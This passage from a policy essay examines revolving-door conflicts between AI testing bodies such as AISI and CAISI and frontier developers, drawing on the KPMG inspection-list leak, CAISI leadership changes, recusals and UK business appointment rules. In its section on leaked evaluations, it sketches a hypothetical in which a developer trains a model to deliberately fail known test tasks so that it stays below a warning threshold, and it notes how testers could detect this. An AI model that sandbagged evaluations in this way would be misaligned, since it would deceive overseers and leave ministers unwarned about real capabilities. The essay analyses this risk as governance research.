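There is no public evidence that anyone who left AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office has passed on such knowledge. Accounting has a fully documented example of how this can happen.

### How KPMG obtained its regulator's inspection lists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation that inspects the work of US audit firms under the supervision of the SEC. It keeps secret which audits it will inspect until it notifies the firm, so that the firm cannot tidy up only those audits. In 2014 the board reported that 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected (46%) were deficient, up from 34% the year before. KPMG's leaders pressed for better results.

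The SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018) alleges that KPMG recruited Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. Before he left in April 2015, Sweet allegedly copied the list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year, the focus of each inspection and the criteria for choosing them, and took the files with him on a personal hard drive.

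On Sweet's first day at KPMG, David Middendorf, a senior partner, asked him over lunch whether the board would inspect a particular bank. Several days later his manager, Thomas Whittle, asked for the board's inspection list. It named 46 audits, and the board had told KPMG about fewer than half of them. The list came too late to be of much use, because KPMG had already locked nearly all the audit files against editing. The selection criteria stayed useful for longer, and Sweet drew on them to help an outside consultant predict which audits the board would choose in 2016.

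Sweet also had friends who still worked at the board. Cynthia Holder, an inspections leader who wanted a job at KPMG, sent him a confidential document in May 2015. About two weeks later she formally recused herself from KPMG matters, but in June she told him that the board had cancelled a planned inspection. She joined KPMG in August.

The next source was Jeffrey Wada, another inspections leader. He no longer worked on KPMG, but he could still open its files in the board's database. In March 2016, after the board passed him over for promotion, he looked up the new list, rang Holder and read her 12 names. This time the list arrived early enough to use. KPMG had issued its audit reports, but its teams were still within the 45 days its policy gave them to assemble the final paperwork. Staff went back over the files for seven banks on the list and suggested changes. To disguise the purpose, another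 partner, David Britt, presented the work as a routine review of all 35 banks in a quality programme.

Wada supplied a preliminary list again in January 2017 and sent Holder his CV, writing, "I am now trying to sell myself to KPMG." In February he read her 47 more names. When Sweet warned one audit partner about a coming inspection, the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information, and her concerns reached KPMG's lawyers. Sweet and Holder agreed to claim that the list had come anonymously by post, and Holder deleted her text messages with Wada. The leak had gone on for nearly two years before a KPMG partner, rather than the board, exposed it.

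Prosecutors called the scheme "a revolving door tainted by fraud" when the Justice Department announced Holder's guilty plea. Sweet, Whittle and Britt also pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada in March 2019. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison. Wada got nine months, according to Law360's *USA v. Middendorf et al*. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million, partly over a separate scandal in which its staff cheated on training exams.

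The convictions were later vacated. The main charge was wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In an unrelated case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, the federal appeals court in New York held that advance word of a planned regulation was not government property. Prosecutors then conceded that they had not proved the inspection lists were property either, according to the law firm King & Spalding. *2nd Circ. Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex-KPMG Exec* (Rollins, 2023) reports that the appeals court sent the case back in December 2023 so that the district court could dismiss the charges. *Ex-KPMG Exec, Ex-Oversight Staffer Get Convictions Vacated* (Jarvis, 2024) reports that a New York federal judge vacated the convictions and guilty pleas of a former KPMG executive and a former PCAOB official in February 2024.

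Holder, Britt, Sweet and Whittle all had their convictions thrown out. The appeal was about what counts as property and changed little in the account of the leak. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that the judge also vacated Holder's conviction for conspiring to defraud the SEC, although the property ruling did not affect it.

### What a leaked AI evaluation would look like

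A developer usually knows that AISI or CAISI will test its model, because it supplies the access, so the equivalent of the KPMG list would be the contents of the test. Suppose an oversight body has 100 private hacking tasks and would warn ministers about any model that solved at least half. A new model can solve 60. A former tester, now at the developer, remembers 25 of the tasks, and the company trains the model to fail on them. If the model could have solved 15 of those 25, its score drops to 45 and nobody warns ministers. An attacker with different tasks in mind would find the model as capable as before.

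This resembles KPMG's work on the seven banks, where the firm went back over the files that inspectors were going to read. Foreknowledge can also do some good. If a developer hears that testers are about to try a new way of extracting weapons instructions, it might fix the underlying weakness, which would make everyone safer. Foreknowledge does harm when the fix works only for the prompts in the test.

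An oversight body could catch the crude version. In the example, the model solves none of the 25 leaked tasks and 45 of the other 75, and anyone who knew which tasks the former tester had handled would find that gap very odd. Writing new tasks would also restore the true score. A leak about methods is harder to repair. Sweet's list of audits was of little use after a year, but the selection criteria helped KPMG guess the next list. If a former tester tells her new employer that the team caps each attempt at a certain computing budget, or never tests in certain languages, that information stays useful until the team changes how it works.

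The KPMG case is also a precedent for the risk to rival developers. In 2016, a KPMG partner was preparing a bid to audit a Spanish bank, and Sweet sent him the board's confidential comments on the audit of another Spanish bank, including where that bank's auditor had fallen short. A former AISI tester could similarly help a sales team by describing a rival model's unfixed weakness.

Such a leak could do more damage to AISI or CAISI than it did to the PCAOB. KPMG had to accept inspections even if it no longer trusted the inspectors. Developers give AISI and CAISI access voluntarily, so one proven case of a developer's secrets reaching a competitor might lead others to withhold their next models. The EU AI Office could still demand access, but companies would probably give it no more help than the law requires.

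Criminal law would not be a dependable deterrent in the United States either. After *Blaszczak*, a leaked test plan would probably raise the same question as a leaked inspection list, which is whether the information counts as property. Prosecutors might have a better case if someone leaked technical details of a rival's unreleased model, because those details belong to a company.

### Good practice that leavers carry with them

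A former tester can also improve a developer's own testing. She might insist on reading the logs of failed attempts, or refuse to accept a low score until somebody had tried a better scaffold. She would also be inside the company while a model was still in development, which is when AISI says risks increasingly emerge. Shive and Forster found that financial firms took fewer risks after hiring former regulators, which offers some indirect support.

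AI companies hire officials for protective work. OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for roles that watch its own staff for signs of espionage, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. The public gains if these people stop a hostile government from stealing a model. But they worked in counter-intelligence, not AI testing, so their moves are little evidence of whether former testers raise a developer's safety standards, which nobody seems to have studied.

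The job a leaver takes is a clue, though an unreliable one, to what the company wanted. Someone who joins a developer's red team brings mainly skills, while someone who joins its policy team brings mainly contacts. But KPMG put Sweet in charge of internal inspections of its audits, a job in which a former inspector should spread good practice, and he used the board's confidential information there.

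Staff who leave for nonprofits raise fewer of these worries because their new employers have no model to protect. Wallich now mentors AI safety researchers in Britain and the United States, so what he learned at AISI reaches more than one organisation. Nonprofits can still have ties to developers, and a careless leaver could reveal a private test there as easily as anywhere else.

Oversight bodies can also recruit more easily if staff can return to industry. AISI staff described their work to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", which implies going back afterwards. A researcher who leaves a £1 million-a-year job for AISI's top technical salary forgoes about £1.7 million over two years, before tax. If she could never return to a developer, she might forgo a similar amount every two years for the rest of her career. Fewer people would then join, and those who did would probably be wealthier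 or closer to retirement. Researchers who had trained the newest models would lose the most by joining.

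## How staff ties affect perceived independence

Anyone can look up where a tester used to work, whereas a softened report or a leaked test can stay hidden for years. Staff ties can therefore damage an oversight body's reputation even if they never affect a finding. The damage varies by audience.

### Five audiences for one career

If a researcher leaves Anthropic to run tests at CAISI, people who have heard of Anthropic may assume that she will go easy on it. Legislators may worry about that too, but they also want CAISI's staff to understand the models. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised the experts at CAISI's parent agency as a "trusted resource" for the leading American AI developers. He counted the companies' trust in CAISI's favour, but someone worried about regulatory capture might see it as a warning sign.

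Rival companies have a more specific concern, because the researcher will see their unreleased models and might one day return to Anthropic. But they may also prefer her to a career official who has never run a large test. In *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door*, a thesis on US regulators, Katic argues that agencies may hire people from industry partly to build industry support for new rules. If so, the appointment is meant partly to impress the companies.

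A foreign government may care less about a researcher's former employer than about her current one, since her report will come from the US government. The current administration may ask whether she is on its side, as Collin Burns seems to have found in 2026.

### What surveys and experiments show

No published experiment seems to have tested whether knowing where an AI tester used to work changes how much people trust her results. The nearest evidence comes from studies of medicine, lobbying and trust in public agencies generally.

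*Women's Health Information-Seeking Experiences and Preferences for Health Communications on FDA-Regulated Products* reports what women of three generations in an urban area said about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Most of the trust they described came from familiarity. One participant said she trusted the agency "because I've seen it all my life", though she did not know what it was. But several women in all three generations who called the FDA a trusted source also saw a conflict of interest between government, drug companies and doctors, and said this made the information harder to trust. Some believed the agency had a financial incentive to promote certain products.

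This qualitative study can show that the suspicion exists, but not how common it is. The women were also talking about the agency's links to an industry, not its staff's careers. AISI and CAISI may be more exposed to such suspicion than the FDA, because few people have grown up seeing their names on products.

Polls on the revolving door mostly ask about rules. LibreTexts' *Revolving Doors and Corporate Capture of Federal Agencies*, a textbook chapter, reports that a strong majority of Americans support a five-year ban on lobbying by former officials, and that a plurality support a lifetime ban. People can support such a ban without trusting any particular agency less. The question is also about officials who leave to lobby, so the answers are weak evidence of how people see an engineer who moves into government.

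A former employer's reputation can also change. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a June 2018 survey in which Americans trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than governments to manage AI. The researchers gave OpenAI as an example of a non-governmental organisation. In 2018, having worked at OpenAI might therefore have made the public trust an official more. The survey is too old to show whether this is still true.

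Officials and companies judge regulators as well. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?* reports a vignette experiment in which 752 politicians, officials, interest-group representatives and people from regulated organisations in six countries read short descriptions that differed in chosen details and then gave their opinion. The experiment tested whether trust depended on an agency's performance and on whether it was national or European. It was not designed to test the effect of staff careers.

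Researchers could use the same design to study careers, giving everyone an identical test report and varying only the tester's background. The tester might be a career official, someone who had resigned from OpenAI, or someone on leave from OpenAI who still held its shares. If about half of readers trusted the career official's report, the experiment would need roughly 1,600 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of five percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. With 752 people split between two versions, it would reliably detect only drops of about ten points or more.

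Even a clear result would measure what people believe, not whether they are right. *The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of the British body that judges whether medicines are worth their cost to the health service, makes this distinction. It describes, among other moves, a health secretary who later advised the drug company Roche on pricing and supply, but it stresses that neither a revolving door nor a financial conflict means that a given person favoured industry. In the theories it examines, the risk of capture rises with the number of such ties across the system. An outsider who sees one former OpenAI employee at AISI therefore learns very little. Finding that most of the people grading incidents had come from the same two companies would be a better reason to worry.

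### The 2023 criticism of the UK taskforce

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Sunak's government set up in 2023. Before its AI summit that November, The Citizens, a British campaign group, published an attack on the taskforce's membership and called it "riddled with conflicts of interest". The group described four people:

| Person | Role | Ties that The Citizens objected to |
|---|---|---|
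| Paul Christiano | Taskforce researcher | Ran a team at OpenAI, which he left in 2021 |
| Matt Clifford | The prime minister's representative for the summit | Co-founded an investment firm whose backers included two founders of DeepMind |
| Yoshua Bengio | Taskforce expert | His institute, Mila, received $10 million from Google in three grants |
| David Krueger | Taskforce researcher | Received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism |

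Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its supporters give priority to the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The Citizens argued that this outlook suited big technology companies because talk of a distant apocalypse distracted from harms such as biased algorithms, monopolies and election disinformation.

That argument is about cultural capture, and it has some merit. A taskforce whose members shared one view of AI could neglect the risks that view left out, and Irving later admitted that company researchers do this. The Citizens' question about how the government had chosen the members was also fair.

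But The Citizens' list treats very different ties as if they were the same. Christiano had worked for OpenAI, which the taskforce was about to examine, and The Citizens reasonably said it was unclear whether he still had a financial interest in the company. Krueger's grants came from philanthropists and gave him no reason to go easy on Google. The Citizens also didn't identify any taskforce finding that had been softened because of a tie, though it could hardly have done so when the taskforce was only a few months old.

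The government had already said in a press release of 18 October 2023 that Hogarth and his department were responsible for dealing with any "actual, potential or perceived" conflict involving him. Hogarth sold his Anthropic stake. The Citizens objected that the same duty should cover every member. It was right on this point, since the government's statement concerned only Hogarth, the chair.

The institute's later work was its better defence. When testers publish how they broke a company's safeguards, outsiders can judge them on more than their CVs. That does not answer the complaint about priorities, because AISI could be very good at testing for biological weapons and still pay too little attention to discrimination. It moved further towards security when it changed its name in 2025.

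Conservative critics in the United States have since made a similar argument. In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI's dangers. Like The Citizens, he treated worry about AI as a sign of closeness to a company. People who leave a developer because they fear its products may therefore be seen as less independent for having that fear.

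### Collin Burns

Burns had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic as a member of technical staff. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to lead CAISI, but within days it had picked Chris Fall instead.

Anthropic was in a serious dispute with the Trump administration. It had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", and the two sides went to court. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), David Sacks, then Trump's top AI adviser, had already publicly accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the previous October. The company had tried to improve relations by adding one of Trump's former deputy chiefs of staff to its board.

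The Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic (Hansen, *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*). The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported instead that Burns was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department decided "to go in another direction", and that a department official thanked him for his willingness to serve (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* both report that he was in the job for four days.

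| Account | Burns's position | Who changed course | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, via Hansen | Director | The White House | He had worked for Anthropic |
| Mitchell | Chosen, still onboarding | The Commerce Department | None given |
| Axios | Four days into the job | Not stated | Not stated |
| Straight Arrow News | Director for four days | The Trump administration | His ties to Anthropic |

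The disagreement over Burns's position is probably minor, because someone four days into a job may well still be onboarding. The accounts differ more seriously over who made the decision and why. A note on Mitchell's story says an earlier version reported that Burns would leave CAISI, so the Daily Signal moved away from the Post's account. The Commerce Department also had a reason to prefer Mitchell's version, in which it changed its own mind and was not overruled. Mitchell did not deny that Anthropic was the reason, and she pointed out that Burns's appointment would have been significant because of the dispute.

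On balance the Post's explanation is more likely, though other outlets that repeat it add little independent support. However, Burns's job at Anthropic was on his public LinkedIn profile, so the Commerce Department presumably knew about it when it chose him. If the White House learned of it only afterwards, the two had not discussed a sensitive appointment beforehand.

There was a respectable ethical case against Burns as director. By early May CAISI had testing agreements with five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI), and he had worked for two of them. If he had to stay out of decisions about both, he would have missed much of CAISI's most important work. He would also have joined CAISI almost directly from one of them.

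But the reported objection to Burns concerned only Anthropic. An ordinary conflict rule would also have raised questions about OpenAI, even if that tie was less pressing because he had left earlier. Neither Hansen nor Mitchell mentions shares, recusal or an ethics review. An ethical objection would be that Burns might favour Anthropic, a risk he could have reduced by selling any shares and withdrawing from decisions about the company. He could not have done anything about the political objection that he came from a company the administration was fighting.

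Political objections to a hire also depend on whether the government is in a dispute with the person's former employer at the time. If Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out a year later, the same CV might have raised no objections. A researcher thinking of leaving a developer for government now has to guess whether the government will still be on good terms with that company when she arrives. There are so few frontier developers that excluding one company's former staff removes a large share of the candidates, and perhaps the share with the most safety researchers.

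The administration was more wary of Anthropic's people than of its products. Mitchell noted an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations. By June the administration was also suspicious of people who merely spoke up for the company. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic brought in a cybersecurity expert during another dispute and that the administration saw the expert as a "radical Democrat".

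The best argument for keeping Burns out also comes from that dispute. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their hacking abilities, and it lifted them after about two weeks. Mitchell reports in *SCOOP* that Anthropic said in its defense that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If someone who had left Anthropic two months earlier had been running CAISI, officials who distrusted the company could have dismissed that endorsement, however careful the tests. Barring him protected the endorsement's credibility, whatever the motive.

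### Chris Fall and the halt to publication

Fall had none of Burns's ties. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit. Hansen's account of Fall's career includes no AI developer. When CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, Fall called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI.

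He resigned in July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department's April statement had called him "the next Director" without mentioning a time limit. Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent agency, became acting director. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but CAISI still didn't have one in November.

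During Fall's tenure, CAISI also stopped publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, says that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, ordered CAISI to pause its public reports in June. The pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order, and it came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons.

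The executive order, signed on 2 June, directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The halt may therefore have resulted partly from a dispute over who should do this work, as well as from security concerns.

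Security is a plausible reason to withhold some findings, since a report on how a model helps with a pathogen could guide someone who wants to make one, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold them all. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro consisted largely of scores on software, science and reasoning tasks, and the model was already free to download. Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June, weeks before Congress asked wider questions in August. He agreed that the NSA's expertise was valuable, but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish where possible, partly because CAISI's reports had exposed security flaws in Chinese models.

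Staff ties also matter more when an oversight body stops publishing its evaluations. A reader who distrusted the people behind the DeepSeek evaluation could still check the nine benchmarks, the token limits and the method of combining the scores. When Anthropic cited CAISI's praise for its safeguards in June, outsiders had only the company's word for what CAISI had concluded. With no report to read, they had little to judge the claim by except who worked at CAISI and who employed them.

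### CAISI's line to the White House

In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage CAISI. Burns left around that time, though nothing public links the two events. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why CAISI's leadership should be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. Burns's appointment was one of those problems if the Post was right about him.

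Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that by November CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

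Both predictions could come true, and such a small body would benefit from more money. But a former Anthropic employee on one test team can affect only the tests she works on, and her colleagues can check her work, whereas an official who can hold back any report can affect all the tests. An informal arrangement is also hard to challenge, because it may leave no written instruction for Congress to request. Jay Clayton, whom Trump put in charge of AI policy in October, is responsible for coordinating efforts to maintain American leadership in AI. That gives the officials now overseeing CAISI an interest in promoting the industry, much as Japan's energy ministry had an interest in promoting nuclear power.

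The politics of AI within the administration were also unsettled. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal think tank critical of Trump, argued that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the government's ability to oversee AI. None of these complaints depends on where CAISI's testers used to work, so an outright ban on hiring from developers would not resolve them.

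### The model that AISI did not test

AISI's independence came into question in September 2026 for a different reason, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit the model and that people in Britain feared only Washington would review frontier AI.

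City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reported that a version with fewer safeguards, for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, had gone only to a limited number of vetted American organisations. British officials pointed to this restriction when asked about AISI's lack of access. The Cabinet Office said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. The article included no explanation from Anthropic.

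Cavanaugh and Camilleri reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, which would place responsibility on the White House rather than Anthropic. On that account, Anthropic was doing what its own government wanted, at a time when it had good reason to avoid another fight. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, and a request that applied to every developer should have stopped OpenAI too. The White House may have made the request only after that test, or the companies may have responded differently.

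If the US government or a company can decide which models AISI sees, it can also influence which dangers AISI finds, even if every tester there is scrupulous. A foreign government reading AISI's work would be right to see this as a weakness. Staff ties did little to help. AISI did not get the model before its release, even though two former officials of its parent department worked at Anthropic by then and Clifford, once the prime minister's AI adviser, had also taken a job there.

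## Rules that manage conflicts and what they cost

A government that hires from frontier developers can limit the resulting conflicts of interest by making officials disclose their interests, sell them, stay out of certain decisions or wait before taking certain jobs. These rules cost money or deprive the government of expertise, and an official can comply with any of them and still have a conflict.

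### The UK registers of interests

DSIT (2024) published registers of outside interests for people whom ministers appointed directly and for members of its boards and committees. Appointees must declare private interests, including those of close relatives, that conflict or might seem to conflict with their public duties.

*Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, which DSIT last updated in February 2025, shows how much a register can contain. Clifford had invested directly in 40 companies, one of which he had already sold, and in six private funds. He also declared a relative who worked at an AI governance nonprofit and had been on secondment to DSIT.

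Readers can also compare registers to find business ties between officials. Clifford, then AISI's vice-chair, had money in the fund Plural Platform and the company Phasecraft. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was a partner at the investment firm Plural and chaired Phasecraft. There is nothing improper in these ties.

The registers don't give the size of holdings, so a £500 stake looks the same as a £5 million one. Some entries are even vaguer. For example, Hogarth's wife had invested in companies that the department judged to be outside AISI's scope, but his register doesn't name them, so outsiders can't check that judgment.

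The larger gap is that AISI's ordinary testers are neither ministerial appointees nor board members, so the public can look up the chair's investments but not those of the person who graded a weakness as moderate. The government does sometimes publish civil servants' declarations. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of interest declaration and appointment process of Suzanne Ashman* explains that Ashman, a civil service appointee, agreed her recusals with the department's permanent secretary, its most senior official.

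Disclosure requires little beyond some paperwork and some loss of privacy. Publishing every tester's holdings might be unwise, since a hostile intelligence service could use the list to decide whom to approach. A confidential register that an outside inspector could demand to see would avoid that problem. But disclosure only makes a conflict known to somebody and doesn't remove it.

### Ian Hogarth's sale

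Hogarth's conflicts were larger than most because he had invested in AI companies for years. When he became chair in June 2023, he held stakes in four companies within the taskforce's remit: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out what he agreed with the permanent secretary. He sold his stakes in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and in Faculty, which was outside the remit. He did not sell his stake in Stability AI but arranged to make no personal gain from it.

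The department fixed the sale price at the June 2023 value, whenever the sale took place, so nothing AISI did after the chair's appointment could change what he received. Without that condition, a chair who took six months to find a buyer would have gained from any good news for Anthropic during that time.

By selling, he gave up the later growth in the stake's value. By spring 2026 Anthropic was heading for a valuation about 225 times that of early 2023. At that valuation, a stake worth $100,000 in early 2023 would have grown to around $22 million, before dilution from later share issues. That gain went to the buyers, whom the register doesn't list.

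Selling shares does not remove conflicts that come from friendships, shared opinions or hopes of a future job. Hogarth also remained a partner at Plural, so even his divestment, the cleanest on record, relied partly on recusal. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions about companies within AISI's scope, to keep out of public purchasing that involved his own investments, and to keep non-public information from his outside interests.

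The same terms would be much harder on an engineer. Suppose she joins AISI with $2 million of a developer's shares and sells them at the price on her first day. If the company doubles in value during a two-year posting, she misses a $2 million gain, about five times her total pay for the posting at AISI's maximum salary. A wealthy investor may accept that for a prominent post, but a researcher in her thirties may not. The US Justice Department's opinion on unvested stock relied on recusal instead.

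### Section 208 and Paul Christiano

US executive branch officials must recuse themselves from matters in which they have a financial interest. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for them to take part "personally and substantially" in such matters. The law also counts the interests of a spouse, a minor child, any organisation the official serves as a director, and any employer with whom the official is negotiating a job.

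*5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), from the US Office of Government Ethics, requires officials to withdraw from a matter that would have a "direct and predictable effect" on one of these interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. The clause on job talks is awkward for a small testing team. A CAISI tester negotiating with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at once would have to stop work on matters affecting any of the three, and her colleagues would soon guess that she was in job talks.

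Section 208 became relevant to CAISI in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano was a senior technical adviser at CAISI and had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both the nonprofit and for-profit boards, but the Foundation said he would attend the for-profit board as a non-voting observer. The Foundation said in a footnote to its announcement that he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters "as well as all model evaluations".

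The Foundation gave no reason for including all model evaluations, but an obvious one is that it owns a large stake in OpenAI, and section 208 treats an organisation's interests as its director's own. CAISI's evaluations also compare companies. Its test of China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, scored the model against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An adviser who stayed out of OpenAI matters but graded Anthropic's models would still affect how OpenAI's models compared.

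The broader recusal is safer, but it deprives CAISI of more of Christiano's work. According to the Foundation, his government work had included evaluating frontier models, in part for capabilities that matter to national security. The recusal took him off that work at an agency where very few people could do it.

It also covers only what he does for CAISI. He can't forget how CAISI tests models or what it found in those of OpenAI's competitors. His committee can halt OpenAI's releases, according to an agreement with California's attorney general quoted in a comment on Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. Knowing how the government tests models could make him a stricter judge of those releases, but it could also help OpenAI prepare for government tests if he were careless about what he shared.

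The same discussion revealed a tie that would not appear in a register of shareholdings. Christiano said that he had no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and has none now. A commenter asked whether he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which reportedly included a promise not to disparage the company. He confirmed that he had signed it and had never addressed this publicly, though he disputed the commenter's source on what the agreement meant in law and in practice. An official who has promised not to criticise a company would find it difficult to write a critical report on it. Declaration forms should cover such promises, since they can last after the official has sold the shares.

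Some critics objected to the appointment regardless of what the recusal covered. One resigned from Constellation, the AI safety nonprofit, arguing that AI companies had captured much of the safety field and that joining OpenAI's board would stop Christiano from speaking honestly about those companies. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice to influence powerful institutions, as long as others stayed independent. Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

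### Matt Clifford's safeguards

Clifford's case, unlike Christiano's, tested whether recusal could satisfy a legislature. Officials let him chair ARIA while working for Anthropic on terms that included recusal and safeguards against his using the agency's information to the company's advantage. He still resigned four days after his Anthropic job became public.

Matt Clifford's new job at Anthropic made recusal from conflicts at ARIA look inadequate. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that he would be the company's managing director of international affairs, handling its relations with governments outside North America. In a House of Commons committee's letter of 4 September, its chair, Chi Onwurah, called this a "global lobbying role" and said that combining it with his ARIA role was "a clear conflict of interest". The Guardian reported that pressure from MPs had forced him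 out, while Clifford presented the decision as his own, and both accounts could be true.

Recusal keeps an official out of particular decisions, whereas the objection to Clifford was that he held both posts. He could leave the room when ARIA discussed Anthropic, but he would still have been the chair of a British public agency when he met a foreign minister on Anthropic's behalf.

Onwurah also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. McDonald, the science minister, replied two weeks later with a list of safeguards but gave no circumstances in which it would. He said he had asked officials to look at strengthening the process.

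The terms for Clifford's last two months were stricter than the ones he had resigned under. He had to stay out of decisions that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. He could not use his position to support the company's fundraising or public profile, and he had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions might clash with his duties. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks. The ban on new partnerships with Anthropic shifted part of the burden from Clifford to ARIA, which lost a possible partner because of its chair's other job.

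### Conditions on leaving the UK government

Recusal covers officials while they are in office. After they leave, the UK relies on its Business Appointment Rules. *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (2025) states that the rules are meant to stop officials from favouring a possible future employer, exploiting their contacts or secrets after they leave, or giving a company an unfair advantage over competitors.

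The rules cover senior civil servants for two years after they leave and normally cover more junior staff for one. Most staff need to apply only in certain circumstances, such as when they have dealt with the new employer in the past two years or have seen its competitors' commercially sensitive information. Most AISI testers who joined a developer would have to apply on both grounds. The department can approve the job outright or impose conditions, including a wait of up to two years.

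The rules also apply to civil servants seconded to other organisations, but the guidance doesn't mention people seconded from companies into government. An engineer seconded from a developer to AISI might therefore return to the company without anyone having considered conditions, unless the secondment agreement included some.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), an independent body, advised on the most senior cases until it closed in October 2025 (ACOBA, 2025). The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over applications from former ministers. The Civil Service Commission took over those from the most senior officials, on which the prime minister normally makes the final decision. Departments still decide all other applications, so the closure changed little for testers.

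Entries that DSIT published for 2025 show that departments' decisions vary widely. The table also includes the conditions that ACOBA set in *Business Appointment Application* (2025) for Rishi Sunak, who became a paid part-time adviser to Anthropic 14 months after leaving Downing Street.

| Person and new employer | Limit on contact with government | Limit on lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Daisy McGregor, Anthropic | No contact for three months | One year, with exceptions |
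| James Lowe, Anthropic | None | None |
| Imran Shafi, Nscale | None | One year |
| Sarah Derwent, One Small Thing | None | Two years |
| Rishi Sunak, Anthropic | Could not initiate contact for two years after leaving office | Two years after leaving office |

None of the four officials had to wait before starting work. McGregor's three-month no-contact period only limited what she could do once at Anthropic. Her one-year limit barred her from lobbying for funding or contracts, or on policies that would benefit Anthropic "in particular". She could apparently still have lobbied for a light rule that helped every developer.

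The exceptions were broad. McGregor could build relationships with the government, work on every part of its recent agreement with Anthropic, and work on anything else where the two sides' interests were "aligned". The entry doesn't specify who would decide whether interests were aligned. According to ACOBA's letter on Sunak, the agreement included Anthropic's collaboration with AISI on evaluating models. DSIT had signed it the month McGregor left, so the department setting her conditions had its own reasons for wanting the work to go smoothly.

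Lowe had no waiting period or lobbying limit, and little more than a reminder not to use privileged information and to check the rules before taking further jobs. The difference from McGregor's case makes some sense, because Lowe was an engineer going to a technical job and McGregor had gone from policy to external affairs. But if the worry is about what a person knows, a technical recruit may deserve the longer wait. Derwent, a communications official who joined a charity, got a stricter lobbying limit than either.

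Charlie Ogilvie's entry suggests that officials were filling in a template. It bars him from using his contacts to benefit an employer it does not name, and it gives his lobbying limit as "6 months/one year".

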